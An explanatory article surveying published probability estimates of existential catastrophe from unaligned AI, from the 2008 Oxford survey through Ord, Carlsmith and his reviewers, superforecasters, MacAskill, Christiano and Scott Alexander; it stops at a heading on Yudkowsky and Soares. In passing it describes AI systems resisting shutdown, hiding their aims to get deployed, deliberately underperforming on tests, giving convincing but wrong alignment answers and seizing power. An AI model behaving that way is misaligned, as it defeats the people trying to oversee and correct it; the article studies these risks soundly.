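# Published estimates of existential risk from unaligned artificial intelligence

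## What do these probabilities measure, and where did the first ones come from?

Existential risk from unaligned artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters have published probabilities for it since 2008, when attendees at an Oxford conference gave a median of 5% for human extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the probability of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the next century. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated 5% by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. William MacAskill published an estimate of 3% in 2022. Other estimates range from far below 1% to near certainty.

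People often call such a number someone's p(doom), short for "probability of doom". In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2026) describes the term as suddenly mainstream and jokes that people make the number up when there are too many considerations to hold in mind. That is a fair description of much casual use. Some of the published figures have more work behind them, but many of them are not probabilities of the same thing.

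### Terms

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an irreversible dystopia would also count. In *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), he calls it a common mistake, even among people who work on these risks, to think that "existential" refers only to extinction. He groups these cases together because humanity could not recover from even one of them, and so cannot learn to avoid them by trial and error.

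In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future. It could result from a takeover, or from people gradually handing decisions to AI systems and later finding they could not take them back. A takeover that people reversed after ten years would be a disaster but not an existential catastrophe.

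The probabilities are credences, or degrees of belief. They can't be calculated from survival rates because nobody has a sample of civilisations that built advanced AI. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that he means the credence humanity ought to have given its best evidence, the sense of probability familiar from courtrooms and betting shops.

A credence is hard to interpret unless the person giving it states the outcome, the end date and any conditions. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. His definition excludes a future in which AI systems permanently rule a few million humans, but Ord's 1 in 10 includes it.

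Some estimates also leave out the period they cover. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The sentence has no end date, and a 50% chance over ten years is far more alarming than the same chance over five hundred.

The conditions attached to an estimate are the part most easily left out when it is repeated. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, reported two figures from a single lecture by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano put an AI takeover at roughly a coin flip if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. Separately, he gave a chance of perhaps 20% that AI misalignment would leave a listener dead, enslaved or caught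 up in the collateral damage within a year. Wilkins's opening sentence drops the "if" and attaches the one-year deadline to the coin flip, a forecast Christiano did not make.

When an estimate in this literature depends on an unstated condition, the condition is usually that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers give the overall chance of catastrophe, while others give the chance if somebody builds AGI. A person's conditional estimate will be higher than their overall estimate unless they are already sure AGI is coming.

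### The 2008 Oxford survey

The first widely cited figure came from an informal questionnaire at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008. Participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. For superintelligent AI, the median answers were 10% for at least a million dead, 5% for at least a billion dead and 5% for human extinction. The median for extinction from all causes together was 19%.

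AI is the only item on the list whose median is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. For nuclear war the median drops from 10% to 1%, and for the worst engineered pandemic from 10% to 2%. This suggests that the participants thought a superintelligence that killed a billion people would probably go on to kill everyone, though the organisers took each median separately, so it does not prove that any one person gave equal answers.

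Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and leaving out zeros raises the median. They also expected cognitive biases, including unpacking bias, the tendency to give a larger total when an outcome is split into named parts, and the availability heuristic, by which people judge a thing likely because examples come easily to mind. Other reasons for caution are that the respondents had chosen to attend a four-day conference on global catastrophe, and that the five-page report plots their answers as grey dots without giving the number of respondents.

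The question also covered the "total killed by superintelligent AI", whether or not the AI was misaligned. That total would include people killed by a superintelligence that faithfully carried out a dictator's orders, but it would exclude a takeover that left people alive and powerless. The 5% is therefore both too broad and too narrow to be quoted as an early estimate of risk from *unaligned* AI.

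People quote it anyway. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* finds no single best way to produce such numbers, but criticizes researchers in the field for often citing badly made estimates when more reliable ones exist. It recommends structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answer again. The Oxford participants, by contrast, filled in a single informal form.

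### Ord's 1 in 10

Twelve years later Ord, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom, published a table of existential risks over the next hundred years. Unaligned AI is the largest entry and accounts for more than half of his total of 1 in 6.

| Cause | 2008 median, extinction before 2100 | Ord 2020, existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% ("superintelligent AI") | 1 in 10 ("unaligned AI") |
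| Engineered pandemics | 2% (the single biggest) | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05% (the single biggest) | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes | 19% | 1 in 6 |

The totals are close, which is a little odd because Ord counted more kinds of outcome. His estimate of the risk from nuclear war was a tenth of the conference figure, and his estimate of the risk from AI was twice the conference figure.

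Where does the 1 in 10 come from? In *The Precipice* Ord says he starts from the overall view of the expert community, that there is something like an even chance of AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task within the coming century. He explained how the rest follows in an interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He gave about a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century, and an 80% chance that, if it does, humans come through the transition still in charge of their future. That leaves 20% for losing control:

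P(catastrophe) = P(smarter-than-human AI) × P(catastrophe, given such AI) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

So the same belief is "10%" or "20%" depending on whether the speaker assumes the AI arrives.

Ord's argument for the 20% starts from the claim that humans control the planet because of their mental abilities, and would give up that advantage by building something with greater abilities. He then considers the agents of his day, which learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent is rewarded for results. Nobody knew how to write human values into a reward, or how to infer them fully from behaviour. An agent capable enough to pursue a flawed reward would have reason to resist shutdown and correction, because either would reduce its reward, and to hide its intentions until people could no longer stop it.

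The expert estimate that Ord starts from is less certain than it appears. It relies on a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine-learning researchers, whose average answer gave a 50% chance by 2061 that AI would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Some participants were asked instead about every *occupation*, and their 50% date was 2138, as Ord notes in a footnote. Ord's figure of an even chance within a century is a reasonable interpretation of these unstable answers, but the survey did not establish it directly.

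The estimate also accounts for efforts to prevent the catastrophe. Ord expected humanity to take these risks more seriously as they grew, and wrote that his figures would have been substantially higher had he assumed business as usual. He compared the total risk to Russian roulette: humanity was heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, and he expected it to remove one in time. Read literally, that puts the total risk without extra effort at about 1 in 3. He gives no such figure for AI alone.

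Ord claims only that his estimates are the right order of magnitude. He says each could easily be three times higher or lower, which for AI means anything from about 3% to 30%. He adds that a sceptic who puts the AI risk at 1 in 100 does not differ greatly from his own 1 in 10, because only moderate evidence would be needed to move a person from one estimate to the other, and either would make the risk a global priority.

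### Why not start from a tiny number?

Ord starts from an overall impression of the evidence, including what experts expect, and adjusts from there. Many people would instead start with a minute probability, because nothing of the kind has ever happened, and raise it only for hard evidence. Ord argues that an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so it will look unprecedented until it is too late, and the fact that none has happened cannot show that the chance is zero. The two methods would give similar estimates if there were plenty of evidence, but with as little as there was in 2020, the estimate depends mostly on the starting point.

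In 2020, James Fodor argued that predictions of the end of the world have a long and poor record, so a new one should meet a high standard of evidence, and he thought Ord's did not. Ord had written that his numbers drew on more than he could fit into the chapters, and Fodor replied that this made them impossible to check. Fodor's own calculation, which showed every step, gave 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's estimate.

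Fodor and Ord both give even odds of AGI within a century. They differ only on the chance that AGI would then cause an existential catastrophe, which Ord puts at 1 in 5 and Fodor at 1 in 1,000. Fodor's main reason for the lower figure is that intelligence does not by itself bring power. Hitler and Stalin, for example, were not the cleverest people of their generation, but rose by winning loyalty and capturing existing institutions.

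The alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave the best answer. He argued that, whatever mental quality does let an agent dominate the world, there is still a real chance that future AI systems will have more of it than people do. He put his own numbers on a revised version of Fodor's steps and got about 8%, which is very close to Ord's estimate and which anyone can inspect. Fodor was right that Ord should have shown more of his working, but that doesn't mean Ord's number is too high. The record of failed prophecies is a good reason for caution, but it is a weaker objection to an argument about a machine that well-funded laboratories were openly trying to build.

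### What the 1 in 10 includes

In the same year, Michael Aird, a researcher working with Convergence Analysis, gathered the published estimates into a public spreadsheet and invited others to add to it. In the 20 May 2020 version, the AI estimates range from Fodor's 0.05% to 50% from Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher. Ord has an entry for almost every kind of risk in the spreadsheet.

Aird cautions at the top of the spreadsheet that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, since many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers and talked at length. Ten similar figures may therefore carry much less information than ten separate judgements would. He also warns that entries listed side by side often measure different things. Christiano is listed at about 10%, but his number is the amount by which one narrow kind of alignment failure reduces the expected value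 of the future, and he called it "kind of a random number". The philosopher John Leslie's 1996 estimate of a 30% or higher chance of human extinction from any cause covers five centuries. That is equivalent to about 7% for a single century, which is lower than Ord's 1 in 6.

Before he built the spreadsheet, Aird had asked what Ord's 1 in 10 was a probability *of*. Ord does not define "unaligned" exactly, and the word could stretch over several dangers:

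- systems that are not trying to do what their operators want
- systems that are trying, and make a catastrophic mistake
- systems that obey a malicious operator perfectly
- systems that serve what people believe they value, when on reflection they would value something else
- systems that are not agents at all, but upset something like the nuclear balance

Ord's chapter is mostly about the first. It also mentions developers who care more about profit or winning wars than about human values, a slow slide into a world run by AI, and deliberate misuse. He calls the last two "other threats". If he left them out of the 1 in 10 and thinks they are more than negligible, his total for AI should be higher than that widely quoted figure.

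Ord's wording in the 2020 interview helps a little. Losing charge of the future in the transition to smarter machines would naturally cover a gradual loss of control as well as a sudden takeover. It fits misuse badly, because some human is still in charge in those cases. The 1 in 10 probably covers loss of control by any route and leaves out most misuse, but Ord could have meant otherwise.

### Ord's view since 2020

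Ord reviewed his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave on 4 February 2024. The leading systems were now language models, which learn by predicting text, and he stressed that they are not inherently agents, so the scenario at the centre of his book no longer applied directly. They had also been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong, so the difficulty had moved from teaching them about human values to making them care about those values. He feared that the race between Microsoft and Google would push AI laboratories into riskier releases. But he saw real progress in governance, as 28 countries and the European Union had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and the United States and Britain had founded safety institutes. His verdict on AI risk was "mixed". He gave no new number, explaining that he had rounded the old ones, usually to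 the nearest factor of ten, and that none had moved that far.

The reassurance about agents did not last. In Metacast's *Toby Ord* (2025), the transcript of a podcast interview that November, Ord says that companies have gone back to reinforcement learning, this time on top of language models, and that this has made the models more like agents again, which he finds "quite sad". He describes models whose written reasoning dwells on how an examiner will judge them, and cases in which a model deliberately did badly on a test because it had learned that a high score would stop its release. Asked about his old remark that AI was the most speculative of the major risks, he said it was "certainly less speculative now". By the following summer he was discussing AI systems as workers inside AI companies, and Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) summarises his picture of a feedback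 loop in which these systems take on coding and simple experiments first, and perhaps more of the research later. The only good news from 2024 that remains is the point about human writing, that these systems know a great deal about what people value.

Wiblin's summary also gives no new figure for catastrophe, but it does give Ord's current timeline for transformative AI, which bears on the first half of his old calculation. Ord describes transformative AI as AI capable of taking over the world and of at least doubling the pace of science. His median date for it is now 2038, and his 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred. That puts the chance of such AI within a century well above the even odds he used in 2020, and at most about nine in ten. If he still thought humanity had a 1 in 5 chance of losing control once it arrived, the overall risk would be between 10% and 18%.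 Ord has not endorsed that calculation, and his 1 in 5 may have changed too. Even 18% is less than twice his original estimate, so it would be within the factor of three he originally allowed for error.

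## How did Joe Carlsmith reach 5%, then more than 10%, and what did his reviewers say?

Ord multiplied two probabilities, and Fodor complained that Ord showed little of his working. A year later, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the argument for catastrophe into six premises, gave each a credence on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and explained each number. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted a public account of its reasons for worrying about AI. His estimate covers the period up to 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers should live to see whether he was right.

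Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. A planning system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. A strategically aware system has a model accurate enough to represent what it would gain from having more power over people and its surroundings. This standard is easier to meet than AGI, because a system could excel at a few of these tasks and be poor at everything else.

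Strategic awareness matters because a system with it would see that power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with a nuclear accident, because contamination is hard to clean up but the system could actively resist people's efforts to stop it.

### The six premises

Carlsmith gave the first premise, that it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070, a 65% probability. He did not argue for this number in the report. He based it on his own forecast of AI progress, other research at Open Philanthropy and expert opinion, and he invited readers to substitute their own estimates.

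Given that, he thought it 80% likely that there would be strong incentives to build them. Many of the jobs people want AI to do seem to need planning and an understanding of the wider situation, and these properties might also emerge unintentionally as systems become more sophisticated. The other 20% mainly covers the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems do these jobs instead.

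The alignment premise is that it will be much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith gave this a 40% probability. He expected it to be very difficult to make a system that would behave well in every possible situation, because developers select machine-learning systems by their performance and don't directly control their aims. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually encounters, and developers can limit its abilities, monitor it and restrict where it operates. Carlsmith thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He was also unsure how often a dangerous system would look safe. A system might hide its aims in order to get deployed, but only if those aims depended on what happened after deployment, and developers would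 probably be watching for this.

If all of that holds, he gave a 65% chance that deployed systems would seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage. He expected some developers to be less careful than others and their rivals to feel pressure to keep up, and he was pessimistic about international coordination given how it had gone with climate change. But he also expected warning shots, meaning smaller failures that alert people to the problem in time, and he thought companies and governments had ordinary reasons to avoid trillion-dollar disasters.

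Carlsmith gave 40% to the next premise, that this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. A trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thought a disaster on that scale could lead to recalls, new laws or even global bans. He pointed out that people have largely held back from cloning humans. But he also thought that a world that had already let things go that far would be in serious trouble.

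Finally, he gave 95% to the premise that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. It might not be one if the AI systems in charge went on to create a good future. Some people expect this because they think any sufficiently intelligent mind will discover what is right and want it. Carlsmith doesn't find that convincing, because an AI programmed to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it gets smarter.

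The multiplication is then:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Multiplying only the first four numbers gives about 14%, Carlsmith's implied chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Leaving out only the first number gives about 8%, his chance of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become feasible. Ord's nearest equivalent to the 8% was 20%. Carlsmith's shorter deadline lowers his figure somewhat, because Ord allowed a full century, while an APS system built in 2065 would have only five years to cause a catastrophe before 2070. Carlsmith says that a later date would raise his numbers. Even so, most of the gap between his 5% and Ord's 10% comes from what each expected to happen after the technology arrived, since Carlsmith was, if anything, more confident that it would arrive.

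### How firm was the 5%?

Carlsmith's estimate fell to about 1% when he used low-end credences for every premise, and rose to about 40% when he used high-end ones. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he was thinking about most.

The product is also a lower bound. Somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out misuse of obedient AI and misalignment that doesn't involve seeking power, so his estimate probably covers fewer scenarios than Ord's.

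Carlsmith tried to account for two doubts that favor a lower estimate, though he admits he did so hazily. The whole picture struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also noted that the people he discussed the subject with most were friends and colleagues who were already worried about it.

In an appendix, Carlsmith runs the argument again with three premises: 65% that APS systems are feasible, 35% that aligning them is much harder, and 20% that they then cause an existential catastrophe. This also comes to about 5%. He deliberately kept the three numbers consistent with the original six, so the match is less reassuring than if he had arrived at them separately.

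### The rise to more than 10%

Carlsmith announced the higher estimate in a note he added to the report in May 2022. The note gives no reason, and he left the six credences unchanged, so readers can't tell which step he had changed his mind about. Greater confidence that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 can't explain the whole increase, because even certainty about that premise would have raised the product to only 8%. He must have become more pessimistic about a later premise, or about routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

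Carlsmith comes closest to explaining the increase in an essay from May 2023, where he says he had come to put less weight on his gut feeling, which was more sceptical about catastrophe than his explicit reasoning. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but the latest ones still startled him, and he concluded that his gut feeling had not reflected things he already knew.

Carlsmith also writes in the essay that a person with consistent beliefs should never think it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will later double. His own credence doubled within about a year. This doesn't prove that 5% was a mistake at the time, but it fits his account of having given too much weight to a feeling.

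His latest public figure is vaguer. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. He gave no date or premises, so the statement is compatible with his 2022 estimate and with much higher ones. He also said that he had spent much of the past year writing up the most promising plan he could see for building superintelligence safely, and that working through it in detail had made him more pessimistic.

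### The reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to comment on a draft of the report and give their own probabilities for its premises. Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews. Another reviewer, an academic economist, declined to make their review public in the same format. The named reviewers were four philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace), two alignment researchers (Neel Nanda and Nate Soares), two forecasters (Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland), and Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel, who had both done research on risks from AI. The two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

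| Reviewer | Feasible by 2070 | Incentives | Alignment much harder | Over $1tn damage | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | >77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
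| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith, 2021* | *65%* | *80%* | *40%* | *65%* | *40%* | *95%* | *5%* |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
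| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest overall estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. Incentives and the final premise account for little of this gap, because on each, all but one of the reviewers who answered gave probabilities within a factor of two of one another. The reviewers disagreed far more about when APS systems will arrive, how hard alignment will be, and whether people will bring a failure under control before it does a trillion dollars of damage or before it disempowers humanity.

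Wallace and the anonymous engineer both ended at 2%, but for different reasons. Each was sceptical about one premise and, taking the others together, more worried than Carlsmith. Wallace thought APS systems unlikely by 2070. With Carlsmith's 65% for that premise, he would have reached 11%. The engineer gave APS systems by 2070 a 90% chance and expected alignment to be hard, but was optimistic that warning shots would prevent a trillion-dollar failure. With Carlsmith's 65% for that premise, the engineer would have reached about 15%.

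Thorstad's figure depends almost entirely on two premises. He gave 0.1% to alignment being much harder, because he wanted a better argument that advanced systems would seek power, and 0.5% to disempowerment, because he doubted that humanity would lose control permanently. Replacing only those two numbers with Carlsmith's gives 0.7%, close to Aschenbrenner's and Garfinkel's estimates. The computer scientist's tiny figure is harder to interpret, because they may have misread the last premise.

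Aschenbrenner gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment and the trillion-dollar failure, but his total was a tenth of Carlsmith's. He expected APS systems later, thought people and friendly AI systems would usually manage to correct a dangerous one, and wasn't sure that a future run by slightly misaligned AI would be so bad. He compared misaligned AI to China, which he described as a badly misaligned and probably power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and a huge military. Other countries have kept China in check so far. The analogy is limited because China can't copy itself and its rivals are roughly as clever as it is.

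The most pessimistic reviewers disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about what would happen after a large failure. Carlsmith thought AI could do a trillion dollars of damage and still be far from ending human control, which would give people a chance to react. Soares thought few systems would be capable enough to do that much damage yet too weak to kill everyone, and he doubted that the world would respond competently to a warning anyway. Kokotajlo and Lifland also thought disempowerment likely once failures became that large. Who is right depends a good deal on how quickly AI improves. Slow progress might give the world years to respond after such a failure, while fast progress could end human control before any government passed a law.

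Lifland published a second set of credences in a separate 2022 post, this time for catastrophe by 2100. He gave 80%, 85%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to about 35%. He raised his credence that APS systems would be feasible because of the extra thirty years, but barely changed the others. He said further reflection could move his overall estimate to anywhere from 10% to 90%.

Some reviewers' overall estimates differ from the product of their estimates for each step. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% overall, partly because he thinks multiplying many steps biases the answer downwards. Garfinkel was surprised by how small his product was and said he would have guessed a couple of percent.

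To get the best objections from each direction, Open Philanthropy chose some reviewers it expected to be more pessimistic than Carlsmith and some it expected to be more optimistic. It chose others because it wanted reactions from thoughtful people with different backgrounds, and some came through the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. This selection partly explains the wide spread in the reviewers' estimates, and the median of about 3% isn't a survey result.

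When the reviews appeared, one reader was surprised that the list of reviewers included no mainstream machine-learning researchers. The reply was that Open Philanthropy would welcome more of them but had not made it a priority to learn how they in particular reacted. That answer is reasonable for people looking for flaws in an argument, but less helpful to anyone who wants to quote the figures as expert opinion.

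Rohin Shah, who was not part of the exercise, gave his own estimate in the Alignment Newsletter. He assigned probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he then corrected to about 4%. He was a little more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies, and called the difference from 5% tiny compared with everyone's uncertainty.

### What superforecasters made of the same premises

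Good Judgment is a company that organises superforecasters, generalist forecasters with an outstanding record on short-range questions. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the company to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report and make their own forecasts for its premises. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered independently, ten of whom counted as AI experts. They then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. Everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023.

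| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, September 2022 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1tn damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall, by 2070 | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

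The superforecasters thought the danger was more likely to arise than Carlsmith did. Their final medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. But they were much more confident that humanity could cope with it. Their medians for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%, and the premise they disagreed with him about most was disempowerment.

In the first round, the median overall estimate was below 0.5% among both the AI experts and the non-experts, although three of the ten experts gave 5% or more.

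The medians for the individual premises don't form a single chain of reasoning. Between the two rounds their product fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the group's direct estimate of the overall risk rose from 0.3% to 1%. The medians needn't multiply to the overall estimate, and the newcomers may have changed the group's mix of views. One AI expert also gave 15% overall with credences that multiply to about 0.4%, so that forecaster either had other routes to catastrophe in mind or didn't treat the premises as steps in one calculation. The broad pattern of optimism about the later steps is probably sound, but the 1% figure deserves less trust.

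The end date also affects these estimates. In answer to a supplementary question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that loss of control of AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, half their figure for APS systems. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, which is more than double their estimate for 2070 and excludes any AGI that arrives after 2070.

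When Carlsmith responded to the results in October 2023, he had moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. The written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions that span decades, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his. He also regarded the last premise, to which they gave 40% and he gave 95%, as largely a question of ethics, which a good forecasting record does little to qualify someone to answer. Still, he accepted that their low estimates had to make him less confident in his view if high ones would have made him more confident.

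## Why do other published figures run from 3% to near certainty?

Carlsmith, his reviewers and the superforecasters all estimated probabilities for the same six premises. Most other well-known figures come from people who chose their own outcome and end date, so the figures differ partly because these people were estimating different things. The rest of the difference is real disagreement, much of it about the years between AI that is roughly as capable as people and AI that people could no longer stop.

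### William MacAskill

MacAskill is an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In an endnote to *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put the probability of a misaligned AI takeover this century at 3%. He thought most of the risk came from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers.

The figure is lower than Ord's partly because MacAskill was less sure that the AI would arrive. The same endnote gives a 30% chance that economic growth this century becomes faster than exponential. If nearly all of that growth would come from advanced AI, then he was giving such AI about a 33% chance, counting the takeover scenarios. His implied chance of takeover once it exists is:

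0.03 / 0.33 ≈ 0.09

Ord's closest comparable estimate was 20%, so the two philosophers differed by a factor of about 2 on the danger of advanced AI and 1.5 on the likelihood of its arrival.

MacAskill also objects to treating takeover as one more way to go extinct. Some takeovers would leave people alive, and AI agents would continue civilisation in some form. He called it an open question how good or bad that civilisation would be. Someone who agrees with him could put takeover at 3% and existential catastrophe lower. Carlsmith, by contrast, thought permanent disempowerment would almost always be a catastrophe.

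By 2025 MacAskill expected human-level AI much sooner, and told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the idea of it arriving within three to five years. Later that year, in a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he recalled giving a range of 1–10% for existential risk from AI on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and warned that the figure depends on what exactly one means. His 2022 numbers already imply about 9% if such AI is certain to arrive, so he could have reached the newer range without changing his mind about how dangerous it would be.

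The same comment gives a wider range, 1–40%, as an example of a takeover risk that is "high, but not extremely high". He was describing a strategic view he shares with several more worried colleagues, that people should try many measures that each help a little, so the range is probably not a statement of his own uncertainty. He is more optimistic than some of them, and he thinks much of the difference may come from expecting a smaller burst of progress once AI fully automates AI research. His best guess is three to five years' worth of progress in one year, though he gives a 10–20% chance to something much larger.

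### Paul Christiano's several numbers

In spring 2023 Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, gave two figures on a podcast. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying there was a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, and perhaps "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reached human level. These figures sound contradictory, but he then published a breakdown, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces. In it, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

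| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by later systems that AI builds |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from takeover, 9% from other causes such as more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths from other causes, 15% other failures such as a permanent dystopia |

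A journalist could report Christiano's p(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, because all four figures appear in his post. Only the 22% is an estimate of the probability of AI takeover. More than half of the 46% comes from harm people might do to themselves with AI or during the upheaval it causes.

He told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his work, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

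Christiano's 15% estimate also rests on his assumption that people will try to prevent a takeover. In a reply to a reader, he put the chance at about 50% if nobody made any effort, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent idea. The coin-flip odds in his 2026 lecture are close to this and depended on a similar condition, so they are poor evidence that he has become more pessimistic since 2023.

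### Scott Alexander and the helpful AI systems

The blogger Scott Alexander put the chance that AI kills humanity at about 33% in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). He set no end date, but he pictured AI as clever as a human genius in the 2030s and AI able to kill everyone in the 2040s.

Alexander's case for survival rests on the decade in between. An AI that wanted to kill everyone would have to invent a superweapon in secret while people looked for signs of it. Less capable systems would come first, and people could set millions of them to work on alignment or defences, with all the data and computing power they needed. Alexander thought these systems would probably be good enough in time.

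The plan fails if the helpers are misaligned too. Alexander compared such a system to a Soviet sympathiser who joins the CIA and behaves like a perfect patriot for years. If people asked a disloyal system to solve alignment, it could give them a convincing but wrong answer. Much then depends on whether people can check a solution they could not have found themselves. He was fairly hopeful about this, since people could take a proposed method for reading an AI's thoughts and try it on many test systems. He was less hopeful that people would react sensibly after catching a few disloyal systems, because they might dismiss each one as an isolated fault.

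Alexander updated his numbers in June 2026, in *My AI Opinions*. He now gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems humanity could no longer stop will want to eliminate it. He would put this at 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as normal commercial incentives encourage. If those systems don't eliminate humanity, he gives a further 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential. This covers partly misaligned AI, but also AI that faithfully serves an abhorrent regime, and a nuclear war or engineered plague on the way to superintelligence. He doesn't add them up, but the total is:

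0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

Alexander's estimate for the outcome he discussed in 2023 has therefore fallen from about 33% to 20%, while his total for a ruined future is 44%. The 33% and 44% figures cover different outcomes, so the difference between them isn't a rise in his estimate. He still considers himself more optimistic than the average person who thinks about AI safety, and suspects this is because he doesn't understand the alignment techniques well enough to see their flaws.

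### Yudkowsky and Soares

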